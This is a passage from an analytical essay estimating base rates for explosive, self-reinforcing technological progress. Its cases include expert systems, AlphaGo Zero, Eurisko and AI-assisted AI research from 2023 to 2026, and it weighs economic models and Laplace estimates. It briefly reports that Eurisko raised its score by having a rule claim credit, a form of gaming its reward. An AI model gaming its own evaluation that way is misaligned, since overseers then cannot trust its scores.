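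The next generation of researchers reasonably concluded that programs needed more knowledge. They built expert systems, which applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from interviews with specialists. In tests, one of the earliest, MYCIN, recommended treatment for blood infections about as well as experts did. Another, XCON, checked that customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers included all the right parts. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook. XCON was much better evidence than any program of the 1960s, because a company was making money from it.

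Researchers also had a theory of why progress might soon speed up. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat proposed that a program's behaviour changes qualitatively once its knowledge passes certain thresholds. If so, slow progress in collecting rules would not imply slow progress later.

The largest plan was Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the trade ministry started in 1982. Its researchers intended to build computers with many processors that would draw logical conclusions quickly, and hoped these machines would eventually converse in ordinary language, translate documents and interpret pictures. The project cost about $400 million over ten years, according to the *New York Times* in 1992. Other governments responded with their own programmes. The US military's Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, and Britain launched the £350 million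 Alvey programme. Russell and Norvig estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

Much of this effort was a response to other people's forecasts. American and British officials increased spending largely because they feared that Japan would succeed. Most government investments in AI in 1984 stemmed from one Japanese announcement, so counting the governments that invested would have overstated the independent evidence of AI's promise.

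The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many expert-system companies failed or changed their business. By 1992 Japan's Fifth Generation project had built machines with hundreds of processors that drew logical conclusions very fast, but the machines could not hold a conversation, and few people had a use for them.

The planners had underestimated how hard it would be to collect and maintain knowledge. Experts often could not explain how they reached a decision, so collecting rules took a long time, and each new rule could conflict with old ones. Digital's products changed so often that its staff had to revise roughly 40 to 50% of XCON's rules every year. The systems also failed badly on cases just outside their subject because they had no everyday knowledge. The first few hundred rules were valuable and took little effort to add, but the systems became harder to improve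 as they grew, which Bostrom calls rising recalcitrance.

The planners also misjudged hardware. The specialised machines were expensive and sold in small numbers, while ordinary workstations improved at the full pace of Moore's law. By the late 1980s a general-purpose computer could often run the same software for much less money, so the fall in difficulty that the planners had expected benefited their competitors instead.

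### AlphaGo Zero

Unlike Eurisko, AlphaGo Zero improved greatly without a person selecting its best ideas. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built it to play the board game Go. An earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo, had learned partly from human games and beaten the leading professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, reports that AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go but no human games, and began by playing random moves.

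The program combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search uses these suggestions to explore possible continuations, 1,600 times for each move in training, and usually finds a better move than the network first suggested. The program plays whole games against itself this way. DeepMind's software then adjusts the network so that it suggests moves closer to those the search chose and predicts the winner more accurately. A better network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

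After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million training games, it beat that version 100–0 while running on 4 specialised chips, compared with 48 for the earlier version. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 4,858 for the best earlier AlphaGo and 3,739 for the version that had beaten Lee. Without search, its network was rated 3,055.

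This loop avoided the problems that stopped AM and Eurisko. The rules of Go determine the winner of every game exactly, so the program could not raise its score by claiming credit, as Eurisko's rule did. Each game required only computing time, and the games stayed informative because the opponent was always equally strong. The search produced better examples than the network could alone, so the network could learn from them at every level of skill.

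The same features confined it to one game. Outside board games there is rarely a perfect simulator or an indisputable winner, and a program can't run millions of medical experiments in a week. More importantly, the loop improved only the network's play. People had designed the network's structure, the search and the learning method, and getting better at Go did not make the network any better at designing them. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero applied almost the same method to chess and shogi, but it had to start again from random moves for each game.

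In 2017, Yudkowsky argued that the result supported his side, because a simple, general method had overtaken centuries of human knowledge in days. Hanson answered the same year that Go was a single narrow task and gave little evidence about how many separate tools a broadly capable system would need. Since AlphaZero had to learn each game separately, the result is better evidence about how fast a system can master a well-defined task than about how fast it could improve in general.

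The training run also makes progress look more sudden than it was. AlphaGo's rating rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 3,739 in March 2016 and 4,858 in January 2017, a gain of over 100 points a month. AlphaGo Zero, published nine months later in October 2017, added 327 points, which is no faster even if it was trained a few months before publication. These programs did improve much faster than the best Go programs before AlphaGo, which were rated about 1,900 and had been gaining roughly 100 points a year.

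### Whether the improver was part of the loop

Yudkowsky replies, as he does about farming and science, that people could never reinvest the gains from computers in better brains. In his debate with Hanson, he imagined that each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised the inventor's IQ by one point, and suggested that such a feedback loop could have ended very differently.

This describes Engelbart's team and the chip industry well, because their tools changed while the people improving them stayed much the same. It also covers the two funding booms, in which people did nearly all the research. Hanson questioned the distinction, because many important inventions extend the range of things that people can deliberately improve, and each addition makes it easier to improve the rest. He saw no reason to call a loop recursive only when it changes the design of a mind.

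Eurisko is a harder case for Yudkowsky because it could rewrite its own heuristics, including the ones that did the rewriting. He called it more recursive than either humans or natural selection, yet it did not take off. Yudkowsky accepts that self-modification is therefore not enough. He argues that the system must also be intelligent enough to find good changes, and Eurisko started far below human level. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, became better than any human at Go but could not change how it learned.

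None of these episodes involved a capable researcher that could improve its own research ability, so they are better evidence about the period before Bostrom's crossover than the period after it.

### Coding

For Engelbart, the tracked quantity is a team's productivity at making tools. For the chip industry it is transistors per chip, and for Eurisko it is the output of useful new heuristics. For the booms it is the general ability of AI programs, which has no good measure, and for AlphaGo Zero it is the strength of the best Go program.

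| Episode | *Rising effort* | *Falling difficulty* | *Feedback* | *Outcome* | Improver's own intelligence in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engelbart, 1962 to early 1970s | yes, until funding ended | yes: interactive computers | weak | neither rule | no |
| Chips, from 1971 | yes: 18-fold by 2014 | apparently, but research productivity fell | moderate | neither rule | no |
| Eurisko, about 1976–1984 | little: mainly one researcher | apparently: heuristics the program could edit | weak | neither rule | partly, at a low level |
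| AI boom, 1960s | yes | apparently: early programs and faster computers | weak | neither rule | no |
| AI boom, 1980s | yes: billions of dollars | apparently: profitable expert systems | weak | neither rule | no |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | yes | yes: neural networks and faster chips | strong within Go | loose rule, for Go only | only its skill at Go |

The result for Go depends on the scale used. The Elo scale is logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so three doublings of the odds take about 360 points. The best programs gained about 3,300 points in the two years to October 2017, roughly sixteen times the earlier pace, so computer Go meets the loose rule. AlphaGo Zero contributed only about a tenth of that gain. The strict rule does not suit a record that rises in steps. The general ability of AI systems did not rise comparably in those two years.

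Eurisko does not count as a favourable period because so little effort went into it. The other five do, and one of them led to an explosive transition under the loose rule, but only in a single game. None of the episodes led to an explosive transition in general machine ability. The episodes overlap, since the same US defence agency paid for much of Engelbart's work and much of the AI research of the 1960s, and the chip industry supplied the hardware for almost everything that came later.

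## AI research that uses AI, 2023 to 2026

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are more general than Eurisko or AlphaGo Zero, and they now write much of the code that companies use to build the next models. The years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 are therefore the closest case so far to the stage just before Bostrom's crossover, though the outcome is still unknown.

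### How fast effort has grown

Staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far AI can speed up its own development. The total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the amount used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still fund most of their spending.

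The companies also use more AI in their research. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models in-house had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

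Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its research is automated, using what it calls an R&D Automation Index. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), Anthropic divided its model development work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the work on this measure. The share was under 1% in February 2026.

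The companies themselves reported the figures for code, coding models and automation. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind its index, and outsiders can't check them because Anthropic published only totals. A model that writes long programs would raise the number of lines of code without making research any faster.

### Whether AI has become easier to improve

Researchers measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to a given level of ability. Most estimates put its growth for language models at about threefold a year. The time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 system, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026, a slightly lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year.

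These gains alone don't show that AI software is getting easier to improve, because recalcitrance depends on how much effort each gain requires. Staff and computing power for experiments also roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort produced only about one doubling of efficiency. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each doubling of research effort in the chip industry produced about five doublings of transistors per chip. By this measure, the difficulty of improving AI software is rising much faster than it did for chips.

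### When the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up if the number of people and chips stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their answer depends on elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In simplified notation, the total elasticity of algorithmic progress to algorithmic efficiency is

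a = d + u · v

The term d is the direct effect of past progress on new progress. Past discoveries can help researchers make new ones, but the discoveries that remain are harder to make. In industries from farming to semiconductors, d is well below 1, and studies of software have found the same.

The other two terms, v and u, describe the loop through AI itself. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, the same computing power trains a model that is v% more capable. When models become 1% more capable, they help researchers improve algorithms u% faster. The strength of the loop is v times u, so if either is zero, the loop contributes nothing.

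The equation used earlier for machine intelligence, dI/dt = k · I^a, can also describe AI research, with I as algorithmic efficiency. Acceleration sustains itself if a is greater than 1. Below 1, growth slows unless companies keep adding people and chips. Even fully automated research would slow down, contrary to what Good expected, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

Nobody can observe u directly, so Cunningham and colleagues split it into two steps. More capable models add to research effort, which also includes people and computing power, and research effort then produces better algorithms. If d is below 1, the condition a > 1 is the same as

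return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. It already includes d because it is measured from past growth, when ideas were getting harder to find.

### The estimate of 9% against a threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Across models, each doubling of training computing power adds about 4.5 points to the index, which is an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula's units. They assumed that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does.

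The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The estimate of how much each point actually adds to productivity is much rougher. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster. In a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09).

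This is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions the survey figure, partly because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Doubling over 16 points is about 4% per point. Gains on individual tasks also overstate the gain to research as a whole, which needs computing power as well as labour.

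The threshold is uncertain too, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The next table shows the threshold for several published rates of progress, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

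At the highest rate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough. But both figures are at the optimistic end, and a gain of 4% is not enough in any row. It seems more likely than not that the loop is still too weak, but this conclusion could easily be wrong.

An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent rise in the gain per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this gain is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared models' decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Even if the average since early 2025 is below the threshold, the latest models could be close to it.

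### The case for an explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known recent case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assumed that AI can do all AI research. Doubling algorithmic efficiency would then let the same chips do twice as much research, so whether progress accelerates depends on the return to research. If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement leads to a larger one.

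The economic model behind this argument has two main parameters. The first, λ, measures how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The second, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the exponent a is 1 + λ − β. An explosion requires a to be above 1, which is equivalent to the return to research, λ/β, being above 1.

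Tadepalli compares estimates of the ratio by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Tom Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Evidence | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
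| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The evidence also comes from years when the number of chips was growing quickly, so it may not apply if that number is fixed.

Even an explosion of this kind would have limits. Davidson estimated in March 2025 that it would most likely produce three years of AI progress, and possibly as many as ten, in a single year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. The number of AI workers that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, so three years of progress would increase 10 million workers to about 270 million on the same chips. Few people still expect this to happen overnight, because experiments and training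 runs take time.

Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues extended the argument in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) by adding links between technologies and links to the wider economy. Several feedback loops that are each too weak to produce explosive growth can produce it together. Suppose two technologies each have an exponent of 0.7, and a 1% gain in either speeds up discovery in the other by 0.4%. Together they behave like a single technology with an exponent of 1.1. Better AI can also earn money that pays for more chips, which train and run better AI.

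The revenue loop is already operating within AI companies. 80,000 Hours estimates that the companies' revenue has grown four- to fivefold a year, while their computing power has grown three- to fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues put revenue growth lower, at about threefold. People who think this loop matters most tend to expect an acceleration over 5 to 20 years, while those who emphasise algorithms often expect one within 3 to 12 months once AI can do the research.

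### Experiments, judgement and weak links

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models. In 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other training. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out by looking at how companies changed their mix of staff and computing power when the relative cost of the two changed. The results were inconclusive, since they are consistent with both easy substitution and none.

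Better algorithms may require more computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older systems with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on the scale of training. If this is generally true, progress on a fixed number of chips would be much slower than the past record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected computing power to keep growing. With a fixed supply, researchers would have had more reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs.

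Human judgement is a second possible constraint. The Next Web reports that review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude produced more code than staff could keep up with. AI also seems weaker at choosing which problems to work on, a skill researchers call taste, though the evidence is mixed. In one large comparison, researchers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's.

Economists call tasks that hold back the whole process weak links. Suppose that AI can do a share α of research tasks, that people must do the rest, and that AI labour is free and unlimited. People can then all move to the remaining tasks. In Tadepalli's model, the most by which total research effort can rise is

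maximum speed-up = (1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. At σ = 0, it can't at all. Tadepalli took his main estimate, 0.61, from an economic model by Epoch AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0 | Maximum speed-up if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
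| 75% | 4 times | 35 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |

At σ = 0, AI that does half of all research tasks can at most double research effort, however well it does them. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this kind of model to the whole economy and argue that weak links restrain explosive growth. Their argument does not rule out explosive growth, because the table shows that the limit rises steeply as the last human tasks are automated. A very large gain could therefore follow a long period of modest ones.

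### Growth spurts that end

A loop can accelerate progress for a while and then weaken. Suppose that training a model has two steps, each costing $1 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the cost of that step saves a quarter of the total. But even if AI makes the step free, the total only halves, and AI can't reduce it any further. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and think it is likely because AI is better at some parts of model training than others.

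Some steps can also be improved only up to a limit. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI helps most with speeding up programs like this because a computer can check the result quickly, whereas testing a new model design may require an expensive training run.

In a 2026 experiment by METR, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. People had been speeding up this training at a labour cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending. This is limited evidence that gains run out, since the agents' results come from a single run on one small model.

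Progress could also accelerate only in narrow skills. A system might become excellent at improving algorithms and at tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, but improve much more slowly at other tasks. The narrow skills are enough for AI to keep improving AI, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate without a similar acceleration in the economy.

Acceleration could also end because improvement loops are unlikely to keep getting shorter forever, as Toby Ord argued in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains unless the slower loops also make progress. He suggests that regulators could require companies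 to report how long their main training loops take.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper questions whether AI labour can be measured as a single quantity, as it is in most earlier models. That measure implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a chip can do on those tasks.

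An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability both to improve fast enough, which means the return on each has to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but people still limit progress on the rest. If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks but has to divide a fixed number of chips among them.

The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year, in logarithmic units, which gives a return of 1.07. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability, using METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. He assumes that research tasks vary in length in the same way as METR's 96 test tasks. Under that assumption, each doubling of the length AI can handle automates about 60% of the research work people still do. That share may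 be too high, because long research projects can be hard for reasons other than their length.

Tadepalli then drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges he chose to span the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. This is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on his choice of ranges and the model leaves out computing power for experiments. The model also assumes that AI never automates research completely, and it gives no separate role to AI with better research taste than any human.

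Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and its rate of progress was the largest source of uncertainty. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

This result is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is probably too weak to sustain itself with today's models. Tadepalli asked whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if the recent relationships between effort, efficiency and capability continued.

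### What the measured trends show

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models' time horizon doubled every 196 days on average between 2019 and 2025, but every 131 days from 2023. Time horizons have since become harder to measure, because METR's longest tasks take a person about 16 hours and METR does not consider measurements above that reliable. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a model is perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, which are mostly routine computer work.

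Growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up, but apparently in early 2024, before AI could have done much of the research. Using data to the start of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its earlier estimate was about 15, so the best score shows no clear acceleration after 2024.

Mythos Preview briefly looked like an exception. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of its score, suggests the model may have jumped ahead because Anthropic made it larger than its predecessors. In that case, progress would slow again as computing power returned to its trend. The score also came from Anthropic, which may tune its models more closely to its own tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not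 by enough to cause a large acceleration.

The strongest evidence of an acceleration came on 5 November 2026, when METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data (summarised in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). Between August and October, METR had access to training data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

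METR concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the change to the use of AI in research, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, some of them thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, far more than the measured gain in progress. That gap is a good reason to distrust surveys like the one behind the 9% estimate.

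The study has serious weaknesses. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions, partly because the details could help others go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

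A company that is catching up with its rivals, for instance, can speed up while the best score in the field stays on trend. The Epoch data also end two months before METR's study. But even a real doubling of Anthropic's pace would not show that acceleration is self-sustaining, because the company kept adding people and chips. Testing that would require holding both constant.

### Coding

The tracked quantity is algorithmic efficiency at the frontier. If it normally triples each year, the loose rule requires it to grow five times as fast in logarithmic terms, or about 240-fold a year, for three doublings, which would take four and a half months. The strict rule requires efficiency to double in less than about two months.

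METR's result can be converted to this measure only roughly. Whitfill and colleagues attributed 46% of the growth in time horizons to algorithms and the rest to computing power. If the same split applied to Anthropic before October 2025, and computing power kept growing at the same rate, then METR's central estimate of a pace 1.9 times as fast implies that algorithms improved about three times as fast. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 1.7 to 5.3. The central estimate falls short of the loose rule's fivefold increase, but the top of the range just reaches it.

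- *Rising effort:* yes. Staff and computing power have grown two- to fivefold a year, and AI does a growing share of the work.
- *Falling difficulty:* apparently. The same ability needs about a third as much training each year, but each gain takes more research effort than the last.
- *Feedback:* moderate and probably rising. At 9% per index point, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself.
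- *Outcome:* open. On central estimates, neither rule has been met.

Unlike in the earlier computing cases, the feedback loop here partly includes the intelligence doing the improving, because better models help to build their successors. The period counts as favourable but is excluded from the base rate until its outcome is known.

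## What the cases have in common and the base rates they give

In eleven of the periods with outcomes that can be counted, effort was rising and difficulty seemed to be falling. Explosive change followed four of these periods under the loose rule and one under the strict rule.

| Case | Unit counted | Tracked quantity | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming after the last ice age | whole species | world output | met | met |
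| Song China | one economy | income per head | not met | not met |
| Dutch Republic | one economy | income per head | not met | not met |
| Industrial Britain | one economy | income per head | not met | met |
| Nuclear fission | one programme | explosive power per kilogram | not applicable | met |
| Nuclear fusion | one field | best energy gain | not met so far | not met so far |
| Engelbart's team | one team | productivity at making tools | not met | not met |
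| Computer chips | one industry | transistors per chip | not met | not met |
| AI boom, 1960s | one field | general ability of AI | not met | not met |
| AI boom, 1980s | one field | general ability of AI | not met | not met |
| AlphaGo Zero | one game | strength of the best Go program | not applicable | met |
| **Total** | | | **1 of 9** | **4 of 11** |
| *Apart:* 66 liberalisations | one reform | income per head | none shown | at most about 5 |
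| *Apart:* 37 technology records | one record | varies | not applicable | at least 2 |

The total leaves out AI research since 2023, which has no outcome yet. It also leaves out Eurisko and the Last Interglacial, because effort was not clearly rising in either case. Renewable energy around 1980 is excluded because nobody has shown that its difficulty was falling. The reforms and technology records are counted separately because they would dominate the total, and the technology records also lack any systematic account of effort and difficulty. There are 37 technology records rather than 38 because explosive power is already in the main count.

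### Estimates from a small sample

The raw shares are 36% under the loose rule and 11% under the strict one. Raw shares are unreliable in samples this small. A different verdict on farming alone would turn the 11% into zero, and nobody should conclude from nine periods that an abrupt break is impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a formula for this situation in the eighteenth century:

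estimate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of explosions and n is the number of periods. The formula assumes that every rate between 0 and 100% was equally likely before the count. It then weights each rate p in proportion to p^s · (1 − p)^(n−s), the chance that p would have produced the observed record. The weighted average is (s + 1) / (n + 2), and the middle 90% of the weight gives a 90% interval.

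| Rule | Explosions | Periods | Raw share | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 4 | 11 | 36% | 38% | 18–61% |
| Strict | 1 | 9 | 11% | 18% | 4–39% |

The formula in effect adds one imaginary explosion and one imaginary failure to the record, which pulls every estimate towards 50%. This hardly changes the loose estimate but raises the strict estimate by 7 points. Adding half a case of each kind, another common choice, would make the strict estimate 15%.

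The strict estimate also depends entirely on farming, and it falls to 9% if farming fails the strict rule. The output figures for farming are largely guesswork. In a comment under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a writer who is evidently Roodman said the long-run data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may offer no more insight than verbal debate.

### How far other ways of counting move the answer

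| Way of counting | Loose rule | Estimate | Strict rule | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main count | 4 of 11 | 38% | 1 of 9 | 18% |
| Last Interglacial added | 4 of 12 | 36% | 1 of 10 | 17% |
| Farming split into 14 regions, success at any time | 10–12 of 24 | 42–50% | – | – |
| Farming split into 14 regions, success within about 1,000 years | 5–6 of 24 | 23–27% | – | – |
| Farming and British industry merged | 3 of 10 | 33% | 1 of 8 | 20% |
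| AlphaGo Zero judged by general AI ability | 3 of 11 | 31% | 1 of 10 | 17% |
| Five computing episodes merged, judged by general AI ability | 3 of 7 | 44% | 1 of 6 | 25% |
| 66 liberalisations added one by one | 4–9 of 77 | 6–13% | 1 of 75 | 3% |

Splitting farming into regions can raise or lower the estimate, depending on how much time each region is given to develop it. The test for success is also easier in the regional rows, where people only need to have developed farming independently. Farming and British industry count as one case if both are part of a single accelerating curve, as Roodman's model implies.

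Merging the computing episodes raises the estimate because four failures and one success become a single failure. If the merged case instead counts as a success because of Go, the loose estimate rises to 56%.

The reforms affect the base rate most because they outnumber the other cases six to one. The last row therefore mainly describes developing countries since 1950, most of which were copying richer ones. Counting the whole wave of reform as one period without an explosion would give a base rate of 36%.

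The technology records give a much lower rate. With two explosive transitions in 37 records, the estimate is 8%, and adding these records to the main count would lower its loose estimate to 14%. However, many of them probably never had favourable conditions, and more than two may meet the loose rule. The share that contained a jump, rather than a lasting change in growth, depends heavily on how a jump is defined. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of trends, a robust jump of any size in 42%, and some jump of at least ten years in 53%.

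A reasonable estimate of the base rate is about a third under the loose rule and between a tenth and a fifth under the strict one. Either figure could be off by about a factor of two.

### Biases in the sample

People forget most favourable periods that did not lead to explosive change, which makes estimates of the base rate too high. Adding two such periods, medieval Europe and Qing China, lowers the loose estimate from 38% to 33%. Adding another 18 would lower it to 15%.

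Other failures are overrepresented because they are famous, which makes the rate too low. Fusion, Song China and the two AI booms are well known largely because they raised high hopes and then disappointed. Without those four, explosive change followed four of the remaining seven periods, and the estimate becomes 56%.

Hindsight probably raises the rate, because it helped to identify the favourable conditions in the early Holocene and in Britain. But counting periods that only seemed favourable at the time lowers it by adding weak candidates. Excluding the AI booms because progress proved harder than experts expected would also rely on hindsight.

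A case can also count as a success only because of which quantity is tracked. AlphaGo Zero is a success only at Go, and fission might not be one if the tracked quantity were the cost of explosive power.

The cases also influence one another, which makes the intervals too narrow. Grace found the same problem among technology records, where four of the ten events with large, robust jumps came from three measures of speed across the Atlantic. In the main count, several computing episodes shared funders and hardware. If the eleven cases contain only as much information as five independent ones, two of them explosive, the 90% interval for the loose rule widens to 15–73%.

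The upward biases are probably stronger overall, because the forgotten failures we would need to add could far outnumber the few famous ones we would need to remove.

### What set the explosive cases apart

The next table compares the cases on four features that might explain the difference. The entries are judgements made after the outcomes were known, so they probably make the pattern look neater than it was.

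| Case | Measured threshold passed | Feedback reached every scarce input | Room before a ceiling | Difficulty rose more slowly than effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Explosive** | | | | |
| Farming | no | mostly: food fed farmers, who took more land | yes | yes |
| Britain | no | mostly: coal, iron and engines helped produce each other | yes | yes |
| Fission | yes | among neutrons, but not in the research | yes | yes |
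| AlphaGo Zero | no | within Go, on purchased chips | yes | yes |
| **Not explosive** | | | | |
| Song China | no | no: land ran short | probably little | no |
| Dutch Republic | no | no: accessible peat ran short | unclear | no |
| Fusion | only with lasers, in 2022 | no: money and large machines | yes | no |
| Engelbart's team | no | no: thinking and outside technology | yes | no |
| Computer chips | no | no: researchers | yes | no: it kept pace |
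| Two AI booms | no | no: researchers and everyday knowledge | yes | no |

The last column separates the two groups perfectly but is useless for forecasting. By Bostrom's equation, improvement speeds up exactly when effort grows faster than difficulty, so the column mostly repeats the outcome. A forecaster would have to measure the trends in effort and difficulty beforehand, as economists have since done for chips.

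Explosive change requires room to grow before a ceiling, but having that room does not predict much. A quantity that cannot grow eightfold cannot meet the loose rule, yet most of the failures had room to grow that much. The land speed record did not. AI Impacts found that its yearly progress rose about ninetyfold, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, around the time of the first jet-propelled cars. But the record has been 763 miles per hour since 1997, less than twice what it was before jets.

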